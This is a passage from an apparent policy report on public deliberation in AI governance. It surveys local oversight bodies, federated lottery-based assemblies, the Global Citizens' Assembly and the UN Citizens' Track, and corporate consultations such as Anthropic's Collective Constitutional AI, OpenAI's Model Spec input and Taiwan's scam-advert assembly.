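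**Data workers** label the examples from which models learn. A *Time* investigation in 2023 found that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through a contractor, earned less than $2 an hour. An American panel would exclude these workers because they live abroad, and a rule against seating developers' contractors would also exclude data workers in the United States. That rule makes sense for well-paid consultants, but a panel should exempt data workers from it or at least hear from them as witnesses, with protection against losing their jobs.

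Disabled users sometimes want fewer restrictions on AI. In 2023 OpenAI limited how an app for blind people could describe faces in photographs, partly for privacy reasons, and some blind users objected that sighted people could see those faces anyway. About one person in six worldwide has a significant disability, so a lottery will usually seat several disabled people. But few of them will be blind, and a wheelchair user cannot speak for someone who relies on image descriptions. Reserving seats for disabled people in general would not solve this, so the panel should also consult blind users when a decision affects them.

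**People subject to automated decisions** may never have used the system used to judge them. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. They had no common identity and at first did not know how many others were in the same position. An ordinary lottery has no quota for such people, but the agency making the decisions knows who they are and could send them invitations on the panel's behalf without revealing their names.

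The groups most affected will change with the decision. A model that writes software may mainly affect junior programmers, while one that screens tenants affects people with poor credit records. Before each major review, the panel could publish a list of the groups it thinks the model will affect most and let anyone propose additions. The developer could comment on the list, but the members should have the final say.

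## Local input and its link to national and global panels

Some AI decisions affect people in one place most. A data centre takes land, water and electricity from the district where it is built, and a police force that buys face recognition uses it on people in the area it serves. But once a frontier model is released, anyone in the world could use it or be harmed by its misuse.

In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies asks the United Nations to respect subsidiarity, the principle that the people affected should decide at the lowest level that can deal with the matter. Applied to AI, this principle divides decisions roughly as follows.

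| Decision | Who bears most of the effects | Lowest level that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Where to build a data centre | Neighbours, and customers on the same electricity grid | City or county, with the state's energy regulator |
| Whether police use face recognition | Residents and visitors | City |
| How a school uses chatbots | Pupils, parents and teachers | School or school district |
| How software checks welfare claims | Claimants | Whoever runs the benefit, often a national government |
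| Whether to train or release a frontier model | Potentially everyone | National governments, together where possible |

The same project can concern local, national and global panels. A town may have good reasons to refuse a data centre, such as protecting its water supply. But the developer can train the same model somewhere else, so the refusal doesn't make the model any safer.

### What local bodies can already do

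Oakland, California, has one of the best-known local technology oversight bodies in the United States. The city set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after protests against a surveillance centre that would have combined camera feeds and other data from across the city. The mayor and the eight council members each appoint one of its nine volunteer members.

Since 2018, any city department that wants surveillance technology has had to write a policy for its use and a report on its likely effects. The commission reviews both in public before the council votes. Departments must also report each year on how they used the technology. The council has since banned the city from using face recognition and predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

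But the council can ignore the commission. In December 2025 the council approved a contract for cameras that read number plates, although the commission had declined to support it. In 2023 San Diego's council approved streetlight cameras against the unanimous advice of its privacy board. These boards can usefully make a department explain what a system is for before buying it, but they cannot stop the purchase.

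Oakland's commissioners are also not a cross-section of the city, because people who volunteer for a privacy commission tend to care about privacy. A panel chosen by lottery would include more residents who worry mainly about crime, and it might approve more cameras.

Amsterdam built a system called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city's Participation Council, an advisory group that includes benefit recipients, objected, but the city tried the system in 2023. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the city abandoned it because the trial showed bias and little improvement on human caseworkers. The trial results probably influenced that decision more than the council's objection, although the council had objected before the trial began.

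A data-centre developer can get around a local refusal. In August 2025, after residents packed public meetings in opposition, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a data-centre complex that would have used city water. But the county had already approved the project, the developer redesigned it to need far less water, and state regulators approved its electricity contract that December. Similar disputes continued across the United States in 2026.

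A lottery panel could have told Tucson's council whether the people at those meetings resembled the rest of the city. The panel would have needed to know who would use the complex and how much power it would take, but officials had signed confidentiality agreements, and journalists, not officials, linked the project to Amazon. A council could refuse to consider an application until the developer publishes these facts.

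Residents can also organise discussions themselves. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer and more structured community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies. A community assembly can meet in a school, a workplace or a place of worship. Its participants usually aren't chosen by lottery, so it shows only what the people who came think. It has no power unless an official agrees to listen.

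*The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) uses the term "AI localism" for local efforts to govern the technology and points to a database of 153 examples. The count indicates how common such efforts are but doesn't measure how many of them worked.

### Reports and delegates

A local group's opinion of a frontier model matters only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the simplest way to convey it is in a report. In 2025 England's Department for Education commissioned a project in which teachers used a toolkit to hold classroom discussions about generative AI. According to Davies, whose organisation worked on it, the project collected the views of more than 1,000 students in six weeks. Students stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers, and the government changed its standards for AI in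 schools.

Summaries become a problem when there are many reports. If 300 community assemblies each send two pages, members of a national panel will not read all 600 pages, so staff or software will reduce them to perhaps ten. A warning from four assemblies of data workers could easily disappear. Scoring statements as Polis does would not prevent this, because the highest scores go to statements that every group supports. Organisers could publish the original reports and let each assembly challenge the summary before the panel sees it.

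Unlike a report, delegates can answer questions and respond to new evidence. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier proposal called pyramidal democracy, in which citizens form small groups and each group nominates a delegate. The delegates then form groups and nominate delegates to the next level, and so on to the top.

If groups choose their delegates by majority vote, the result can badly distort opinion. Suppose 125 people form 25 groups of five, and each group chooses a delegate. The 25 delegates form five groups, and the five delegates from those groups choose one person. A faction needs three votes to win a group, so 27 well-placed supporters (3 × 3 × 3) can choose the person at the top, even if the other 98 people disagree. A minority with one member in every original group makes up a fifth of the population but may not get a single delegate.

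### Drawing a higher panel from lower ones

Halpern and colleagues propose a lottery instead. In a federated assembly, two or more assemblies agree to form a parent assembly for questions they share, and all its members come from theirs. Parent assemblies can then join to form a larger one. Organisers don't have to recruit from scratch each time, because they draw from people who have already agreed to serve.

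Suppose two regions, East and West, each have an assembly of 40, and they set up a parent assembly of 40 to advise on frontier models.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Seats on the regional assembly | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of a regional seat | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Seats on the parent assembly | 30 | 10 |
| Chance that a regional member moves up | 75% | 25% |
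| Overall chance of a parent seat | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

People in West are three times as likely as people in East to get a regional seat, but West's regional members are only a third as likely to move up, so people in both regions have the same overall chance of moving up. If each region sent 20 members instead, someone in West would have three times the chance of someone in East.

The lottery has to meet three fairness guarantees:

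- everyone who has signed up has the same chance of a seat on the parent assembly;
- over many draws, each region gets on average at least its proportional share of the seats;
- no single draw gives a region fewer seats than its share rounded down.

The federated method always gives West its ten seats, whereas a plain lottery among all 400,000 people would give it five or fewer about 4% of the time. If the populations were 305,000 and 95,000, the shares would be 30.5 and 9.5 seats, so the method would choose at random between a 30–10 split and a 31–9 split.

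A simple procedure meets all three guarantees when everyone belongs to just one local assembly. It fixes how many seats each region gets and then fills them by drawing members from that region at random. The same procedure works for any number of levels, such as cities within states within a country.

People could also sign up for assemblies on particular subjects, such as AI in schools, which would give someone in several assemblies several routes to the top assembly. To correct for this, the method counts a person in two groups as half a person in each when it works out the groups' shares. It also bars some members of each assembly from moving up to the assembly that combines the subjects, and people who have joined more groups are more likely to be barred. As a result, a group may get one seat fewer than its rounded-down share, which matters little to a group due ten seats but could leave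 a group due one with none.

For more tangled networks, nobody has proved that a lottery meeting all three guarantees always exists. Halpern and colleagues generated 6,400 random examples, and their program found such a lottery for all but 15, though some took hours. The 15 failures were all among the largest networks.

Moving members up by lottery preserves the disagreement within their regional assembly. If East's assembly opposed a model's release by 28 votes to 12, its 30 members on the parent assembly would include nine supporters of the release on average, whereas delegates elected by the majority might all be opponents. Nobody has instructed the members chosen by lottery to defend East's decision, so East should also send a written report.

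The guarantees also cover only people who sign up. If just 50,000 people in West signed up, its share would fall from ten seats to between five and six. Organisers could use census figures and keep West's ten seats, but then each person who signed up there would have twice the chance of someone in East. The method also sets no quotas for age or education. Halpern and colleagues see that as an advantage, because organisers no longer decide which traits count, but a parent assembly could easily consist mostly of graduates.

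A developer's supporters could also create fake accounts to gain seats. The proposed defence is to start with small communities whose members know each other, each of which federates only with communities it trusts. This could make it hard for newcomers to a town to join.

The method would need more work before a standing panel could use it. It makes a single draw, and Halpern and colleagues suggest redrawing every assembly at fixed intervals, which would remove all the experienced members together. They leave gradual replacement for later research. Members who move up to the parent assembly would also have to serve on two panels at once, and organisers would have to decide whether they must leave the parent assembly when their regional term ends.

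### The Global Citizens' Assembly

The Global Assembly is the nearest thing to a working global panel, and has so far dealt with climate and food. The first, in 2021, combined a core assembly of about 100 people, chosen by lottery, with community assemblies that anyone could run. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated its design and effects. A second assembly, on food systems and climate, met in early 2026.

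| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 100 | 105 |
| Online meetings | 20 sessions, 68 hours | 14 sessions, 42 hours |
| Dates | 7 October to 18 December | 17 January to 14 March |
| Related UN climate conference | COP26, November 2021 | COP30, November 2025 |
| Result | A declaration | 22 calls to action |

For the 2026 assembly, an algorithm picked points on a map and organisers looked for a trusted community organisation near each one. Each organisation recruited five to ten candidates, according to Global Assemblies' *The Civic Assembly*. A second algorithm chose one candidate per point so that the group resembled the world's population in gender, age and education. The local organisation then supported that member, which helps people who have poor internet access or have never joined an online meeting. But the lottery could only choose from people the organisations were able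 to reach.

The members came from 60 countries and territories, according to Global Assemblies' *22 Calls to Action*, so at least two-thirds of the UN's member states had no member. There were 105 seats for more than eight billion people, or one for about every 78 million. Running an assembly across so many languages and time zones is also expensive. The 2021 core assembly needed a team of more than 50 people to support its 98 active participants, according to the Global Assembly's process plans.

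In 2021 the community assemblies used the same learning materials as the core assembly, and organisers included feedback from the communities in the final report. Discussion can also spread from a global assembly to local communities. Global Assemblies gives the example of Anna Mbabazi, who took the discussion home to her own community after serving as a member. For a later series on food, the organisers combined the 2026 assembly's conclusions with an analysis of more than 7,000 other participatory processes. No member could have read all of those, so the analysts had a lot of influence over what counted as the world's opinion.

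The assemblies' influence on governments is much harder to find. People Powered's *Evaluation of the Global Assembly* summarises the 2023 evaluation, which found logistical difficulties, problems with representation and weak links to policymaking. Verhulst and Chwalisz are harsher, and see hardly any concrete effect beyond the participants' own experience. They describe the 2021 declaration as seven broad statements, one of which calls on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement.

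Timing made influence less likely. The 2021 declaration reached COP26 while the assembly was still meeting, and by then governments had largely settled their positions. Members of the 2026 assembly first met about two months after COP30 ended. Davies presents this assembly as a model of how citizens can connect with global decisions, because the organisers developed it with the Brazilian government, which hosted the conference. Its members could still have influenced how Brazil followed up COP30, but not the 56 decisions that UN Climate Change's *COP30 Presidency releases Executive Report and outlines next steps* (2026) counts among the conference's results.

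Patel and Wilson reported in March 2025 that the permanent assembly planned to start discussing AI in early 2026, but it discussed food instead. In his submission to the UN, Davies was still arguing that an assembly on AI would be easier to fund if the UN's coming talks on AI governance clearly committed to engaging with one.

### The Citizens' Track and its docking points

In July 2026 a group of researchers and campaigners proposed a more permanent link. They published a white paper on the day the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The paper, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls for community assemblies around the world, citizen deliberation across borders, and "docking points" to connect both to official meetings. A docking point is a fixed place in an official process where the results of public deliberation get a hearing and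 an answer.

Davies suggests several ways to link citizen panels to the Dialogue, including a chance to influence the agenda before it meets and time on the main programme. A cross-border assembly could report to governments alongside the UN's scientific panel on AI. Someone would then track what happened to each recommendation and tell the participants. For example, the Dialogue's chairs might publish a question in January about safety tests in languages with few speakers. Community assemblies could discuss it by March, a cross-border assembly could consider their reports in April, and governments could respond at the meeting in May.

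The white paper came with a collection of more than 80 case studies, which involved over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). They show that organisers can get the public to discuss AI almost anywhere. Whether governments will act on the results depends mostly on what happens at the docking point. Time on a programme obliges officials to listen, but not to change anything.

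The UN gave the idea a limited welcome. The white paper's launch was an official side event, and supporters ran a stand at a neighbouring AI summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue itself drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, promised governments a place in the Dialogue, saying it gave "every country a seat at the table".

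Afterwards the co-chairs listed four areas where views were converging: AI's benefits and risks, the divide between richer and poorer countries, human rights, and international cooperation. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short account from the UN's technology office (ODET), includes "multistakeholder engagement" under international cooperation, the UN's term for involving companies, academics and campaign groups as well as governments. The list of four areas does not mention a citizens' track or a panel chosen by lottery.

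In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions object that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented and that there were few chances to talk directly with governments. They ask for help with visas and more speaking roles for civil society organisations. These requests are reasonable, but granting them would not replace a citizens' track, because campaigners, like company executives, are not a cross-section of the public.

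The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The organisers want hundreds of community assemblies to contribute to it, but Connected by Data (2026) acknowledged that, at the end of July, the project had no dedicated budget for its next steps. Supporters held workshops in September to design a toolkit for the assemblies, but by then they had not announced any UN commitment to a docking point.

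### The localism objection

Verhulst and Chwalisz think much of this effort is misdirected, and would rather divide the money for a global citizens' assembly among local and regional ones. They argue that no public authority at the global level has "teeth", even if a global assembly sounds attractive. Global bodies mostly publish broad principles that nobody can enforce, whereas a city can cancel a contract or change how its schools use software. Local people also know more about local conditions, and they are more likely to trust a process when they can see what it changes.

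Patel and Wilson reply that the power to shape AI is global and held by a few companies and state-backed laboratories. National rules tend to come after the harm, and local rules have even less reach. Oakland can stop its police from using a model, but it has no say in whether a company in nearby San Francisco releases it.

Advocates of local panels are right that a global assembly has no one to enforce its decisions, and advocates of a global assembly are right that a city has no authority over frontier developers. That leaves national governments and the European Union, which can write binding rules for companies in their jurisdiction. Verhulst and Chwalisz themselves suggest a series of national assemblies on a common question to advise the EU. Chwalisz has also said that local work should enrich international coordination, not replace it, according to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation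 can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. If there were time, Landemore would also prefer to build from national deliberations to a global assembly.

Cities can gain some influence over developers by coordinating their purchases. In 2023, San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition, through which hundreds of public agencies share standard contract terms and a form on which sellers describe how their AI works. A company may ignore one city's questions but will find it harder to ignore the same form from hundreds of customers. However, this affects products already for sale, after the developer has trained the model and decided how much risk to accept.

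Local views on frontier models should go first to a national or EU panel, because national governments and the EU have the best chance of making a developer comply. An American panel could reserve some seats for members drawn by lottery from assemblies in other countries. These members would have no vote, and so no veto over American law, but they could question witnesses, and the panel would have to hear their views before advising on a release.

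## Public deliberations on AI held so far

Companies and governments have consulted the public about AI many times since 2023, but often without letting people discuss it with each other. Surveys and interviews record what people already think, while in a deliberation people hear each other's reasons and can change their minds, as they could on an oversight panel. The table sorts the main exercises by whether participants deliberated.

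| Exercise | People | Did they discuss AI with each other? | One-off or continuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 | No, they voted on each other's statements | One-off |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 each | Yes, in small online groups | Two separate events |
| Taiwan's assembly on scam adverts, 2024 | 447 | Yes, at tables of ten | One-off |
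| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | Yes, over three weekends | One-off |
| OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec, 2025 | Over 1,000 | No, they ranked answers | One round |
| Joint company forum on AI agents, 2025 | About 500 | Yes, in small online groups | One round |
| Anthropic's AI-led interviews, 2025 | 80,508 | No | One round |
| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | 51,993 | No | Repeating survey |
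| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience | About 150 | Yes, in three sessions | One of a series on different subjects |

None of the sponsors is known to have let participants decide whether to train or release a model. The companies mostly asked them how a chatbot should behave, and the governments asked what the law should do about AI's effects.

### How a thousand Americans wrote a model constitution

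The best-documented exercise is the one Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it turned people's opinions into training instructions:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region.
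2. On Polis, each person voted on at least 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could then add new ones. The organisers wrote 21 statements to get people started, and participants contributed 1,127.
3. CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements.
4. The researchers ranked these by their Polis score and kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
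5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic seeks public help to govern AI models* (2023). About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible, including to disabled people. The public's principles also tended to describe what a chatbot should do, while Anthropic's staff had focused on what a chatbot should avoid.

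The sample in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) was less representative than its quotas suggest. People could take part only if they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The organisers added this filter because participants in earlier trials had been confused and submitted statements unrelated to AI. They expected it to do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% hadn't, and many of the 58% had probably never talked about it. A citizens' assembly would have taught these people about AI instead of leaving them out.

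Participants also saw only a small share of the statements others had written. They cast 38,252 votes, about 14% of the number needed for everyone to vote on all 275 statements. Blair and colleagues found that Polis rankings become unreliable when this many votes are missing. The median statement scored 0.70 and the cut-off was 0.723, so small errors could have determined whether many statements passed.

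*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly true, because a minority could block a principle if the Polis software identified it as an opinion group. Polis found two such groups, one with nearly twice as many members as the other, and scored each statement by multiplying their levels of agreement. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group still needed the support of about 76% of the smaller group to reach the required 0.723.

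The choice of what counted as relevant is harder to defend. CIP did the moderating alone, so Anthropic's staff did not delete statements about their own product. But the two organisations had agreed to exclude statements about things the model could not do, or about its capabilities rather than its values. CIP removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no way to report anything. Some models can now send emails, so the same statement would raise a question today about what they should do.

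Huang and colleagues also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record. That proposal concerns who may use the technology, which is a matter of governance. They acknowledge that their method leaves out decisions about how a company is run, and worry that it could distract people from those decisions.

### Training a model on the result

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Anthropic uses many such choices to train another model to score answers, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

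The researchers trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether each model fell back on stereotypes when a question left out the information needed to answer it. For instance, a question might describe two job applicants, one of them disabled, and ask which was less competent. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and nationality. The gap was especially large for disability, possibly because the public had asked for accessibility.

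It is less clear which model people found more harmless. Anthropic reported no significant difference in 2023. The 2024 paper reports a barely significant lead of 22 Elo points for Anthropic's model. The effect is small in any case, since such a lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper's table also labels these scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

The models sometimes behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model refused political questions more often, which made its answers two to three percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Asking a chatbot to be impartial may therefore make its answers less like those of every group, and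 people who ask for impartiality may want that.

None of these tests directly measured how closely either model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic says was probably a mistake because those prompts had little to do with some of the public's principles.

Early versions of both models were also annoying. One answered "hey" by apologising for its earlier harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data about harmlessness. That weighting affects how a model trades safety against usefulness, and no participant had voted on it. An oversight panel that approved a constitution would have to ask about such settings too. Anthropic's researchers doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, so a panel could hardly carry out or check this work alone.

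### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic published the full text of the public constitution in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), so outsiders can compare it with the company's own constitution. Anthropic (2023) promoted the method in a policy memo that December.

In March 2024, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company added a principle from the project to Claude's constitution. The principle tells the model to be understanding of disabled people and accessible to them, and the company credits this addition with reducing stereotypes in the model's answers. Most of the other principles had not changed since May 2023.

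Anthropic adopted only one of the public's 75 principles, although about half the public's ideas were already in its constitution. The addition was useful and shows that public input can reach a commercial model. But Anthropic chose which idea to adopt and did not have to explain why it left out the rest, such as the request for balanced information that reflects all sides.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it calls the "final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave", and it requires any other training to be consistent with it. As Landemore points out, a small internal team wrote the document, with contributions from a few outside experts and from Claude itself. The constitution is still in use, and Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with the constitution's values.

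Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution, according to Fortune (2026), so there will be chances to involve the public. The 2023 method would need to change first, because voting on one-line statements suits a list of rules, and the new constitution is a long text that explains the reasoning behind it. A panel could discuss whole passages or judge how Claude should handle particular cases. The constitution covers Anthropic's main production models but not necessarily those it uses internally, which could be among its most dangerous.

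The 2023 participants had no continuing role, so they were not in a position to ask what had happened to their principles when the company rewrote the constitution. A standing panel with a log of past requests could have raised that question with the company.

### Interviews and surveys

Anthropic has since consulted far more people, but without having them talk to each other. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude that asked about their hopes and fears. Anthropic says it had first tested this interviewer on 1,250 professionals, partly to learn what users want from its models. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part in the larger study, in 70 languages. The results came out in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*.

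Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common hope, at 18.8%, was to do better and more meaningful work. The most common worries were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human control over decisions (21.9%). Another 14.7% worried about governance, including weak democratic oversight, and 6.7% mentioned existential risk.

Interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would miss. Many people first asked for help with office work, then talked about time with their families when the interviewer asked what that help would make possible. However, everyone interviewed already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Claude, the company's own product, also chose the follow-up questions and sorted the answers into categories, although a small team of researchers analysed the results.

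The Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, included people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government was trusted by 20% and independent experts by 43%. The survey also found that 71% of respondents, and 68% of Republicans, wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI.

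These results make it hard for developers to claim that the public is content to leave decisions to them. The results give less support to any particular alternative. The preference for experts could be an argument for guardianship, or it could just mean that people want competent advice.

The wording of a question also strongly affects the answers. In the survey, 64% of Americans were worried about job losses when they saw that fear on a list, whereas 22% of Claude users raised jobs or the economy in answer to an open question. The two groups differ, but ticking a box also takes less effort than thinking of a worry unprompted. Neither figure shows what people would want a developer to do after hearing the arguments.

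Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly and to extend it beyond the United States. Repeating it will show how opinion changes, but each round will use a different sample, so respondents cannot follow up on the company's promises. Anthropic presents its proposals for compulsory safety tests and for government power to block dangerous models as relevant to the findings, but does not claim that the survey changed those proposals.

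### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI's first step was its 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to build and test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams had applied, according to Landemore, who advised the programme. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding.

Andrew Konya and colleagues asked Americans how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information and questions about wars. They used software to find answers that different groups supported and GPT-4 to turn these into draft rules, which experts and the public then revised. The final rules had between 75% and 81% support. A full run of the process took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, far less than a citizens' assembly.

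The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, asked 500 Americans to think about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot helped each person work out which values they thought mattered in the case. Other participants then compared two of these values and judged whether one was wiser. The team combined these judgements into a map of which values participants considered wiser, which a developer could use to train a model. About 89% of the participants thought the final map was fair, even if it had not ranked their own value highest.

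These satisfaction figures are encouraging, but little depended on the outcome. People may accept losing less readily when the result decides how a product used by millions will talk about abortion.

In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI to survey about 1,000 Americans and hold a roundtable. Before the report was ready, Audrey Tang said in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that people disliked the idea of OpenAI secretly adjusting its models for everyone and wanted the company to be more accountable to its users.

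After the grants ended, OpenAI set up a team to collect public input on its models. In August 2025 it published the results of a consultation on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked different answers to the same prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with what the Spec would favour and found that they mostly agreed. It turned the disagreements into possible amendments and adopted some of them.

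Asking people to judge actual answers avoids a weakness of the Anthropic project, whose participants voted on general principles without seeing what those principles would mean in practice. OpenAI also published the data and explained why it rejected some of the participants' preferences. For example, some participants wanted the models to write political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because it feared large-scale political persuasion.

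That refusal was probably wise, but it shows how little power participants had. OpenAI chose the prompts, turned the answers into proposals and decided which to accept. Nobody who shared OpenAI's worry explained it to the participants either, so they had no chance to reconsider. Landemore thinks the 2023 programme fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would have allowed.

### Meta's forums and a joint one

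Meta's Community Forums, deliberative polls run with Stanford, let participants talk to each other. The first, in 2022, covered 32 countries but dealt with harassment in virtual reality rather than AI. Two later forums on generative AI covered questions such as whether chatbots should disclose that they are AI, how they should deal with cultural differences and how long they may keep people's data.

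The 2023 forum had participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In each country, most participants were willing to let a chatbot use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew about it. They accepted human-like chatbots on the same condition.

These conclusions are useful to a company that designs chatbots, and they suited Meta, which makes money from personal data and had just introduced chatbots with the faces of celebrities. This doesn't mean the forum was unfair, but a company could easily meet the condition "as long as users know" by adding a line to its privacy settings. A follow-up panel could have checked whether users did know.

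It is hard to trace any feature of Meta's products to the forums. Rose, who worked on the Stanford partnership while at Meta, writes that companies and governments saw many of the early exercises as "nice to have", which made it easy to keep them separate from important decisions.

The Stanford partnership has since grown into a joint effort by several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. At its first forum, in November 2025, about 500 people in the United States and India gave their views on AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making purchases. Participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks but more cautious about health and money, where they wanted the user to approve the agent's actions.

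A forum run jointly by several companies has an advantage over one run by a single company. If only one firm makes its agent ask for approval before every payment, customers may switch to a rival that doesn't. A shared conclusion could help all the firms adopt the same rule, because each would have more reason to expect the others to adopt it too. But the forum did not require any company to do so.

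### Taiwan and the fake adverts

The strongest claim that a deliberation on AI changed the law comes from Taiwan. In early 2024, scammers were using AI to make fake video adverts of celebrities recommending investments. The government did not want to censor the internet, so it asked the public what to do.

Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, as Audrey Tang, then the minister, recalls on archive.tw. From the people who responded, organisers chose 447 who together resembled the population. They met at tables of ten, where an AI system moderated but made no proposals. An idea moved forward only if its proposer could convince the other nine people at the table.

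Tang gives examples of the results in an interview on archive.tw (2025). Most participants wanted:

- a digital signature on adverts, so that anyone could see who was behind them;
- platforms to pay for the damage if they showed an unsigned advert that cheated someone;
- the government to slow down connections to a foreign platform that refused to accept this liability.

Although no party had a majority, the legislature amended the law on digital signatures that May and passed an anti-fraud law in July. Tang says fake adverts of this kind had essentially disappeared from Taiwan by 2025.

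This is a much quicker and more concrete result than Ostbelgien's 34-month cycle produced, but most of the evidence comes from the minister who organised the assembly. Taiwan had already tightened its rules on online investment adverts in 2023, and fraud was so unpopular that the legislature might have acted anyway. The assembly may have helped mainly by showing politicians that people across the population supported tough rules for platforms.

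The subject was also easier than a frontier model's release. Participants had seen the adverts, the harm was obvious, and the platforms did not want to lose their Taiwanese customers. People judging an unreleased model would have to consider harms that might never happen.

The scam assembly grew out of the "alignment assemblies" that Tang and CIP introduced in 2023, which TIME described as online forums where ordinary citizens discuss the uses, ethics and regulation of AI. Taiwan planned one for that summer, with an online round on Polis in June and a face-to-face meeting in July. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said that a similar process called vTaiwan had already led to half a dozen laws and regulations, including rules for Uber. This experience probably made it easier for officials to act on the scam assembly's results in 2024.

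### Citizens' panels in Europe and the United States

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the EU Council in 2024. Sixty residents chosen by lottery met over three weekends between February and April. They could advise on Europe's longer-term approach to AI, but they met too late to influence the AI Act, its main law on the subject. EU negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024.

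In November 2023, Connected by Data brought together a panel of 11 members of the public to follow the events around the UK's AI Safety Summit. The panel asked for a system of AI governance with citizens at its centre. The summit's participants had not commissioned the panel's advice and did not have to respond to it.

The European Commission convened about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states for its European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience. After three sessions over three months, they gave the Commission 23 recommendations, as The Brussels Times reports. The process also included contributions from an online platform and more than 500 local events.

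AI was only one of the panel's ten or so subjects, which also included social media, inequality and preparing for crises. The recommendations on technology were mainly about reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy, the parts of AI that voters encounter every day. The panel's 23 recommendations therefore don't show what Europeans think about frontier models, a subject that would need a separate panel.

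The Commission said the proposals would inform its work on democratic resilience and build on the European Democracy Shield, an initiative it presented in November 2025. This is a weaker commitment than the one Ostbelgien's parliament makes, because the Commission could consider an idea without anyone being able to tell. The Commission could easily improve on this by publishing a separate answer to each of the 23 recommendations.

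In the United States, much of the recent activity is at state and county level. Rose mentions a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington state, the Common Ground Panels in Utah, and the state programme Engaged California. These projects could show whether officials respond better to discussions they organise locally, but counties have no power over what a frontier developer trains.

### Where people agree

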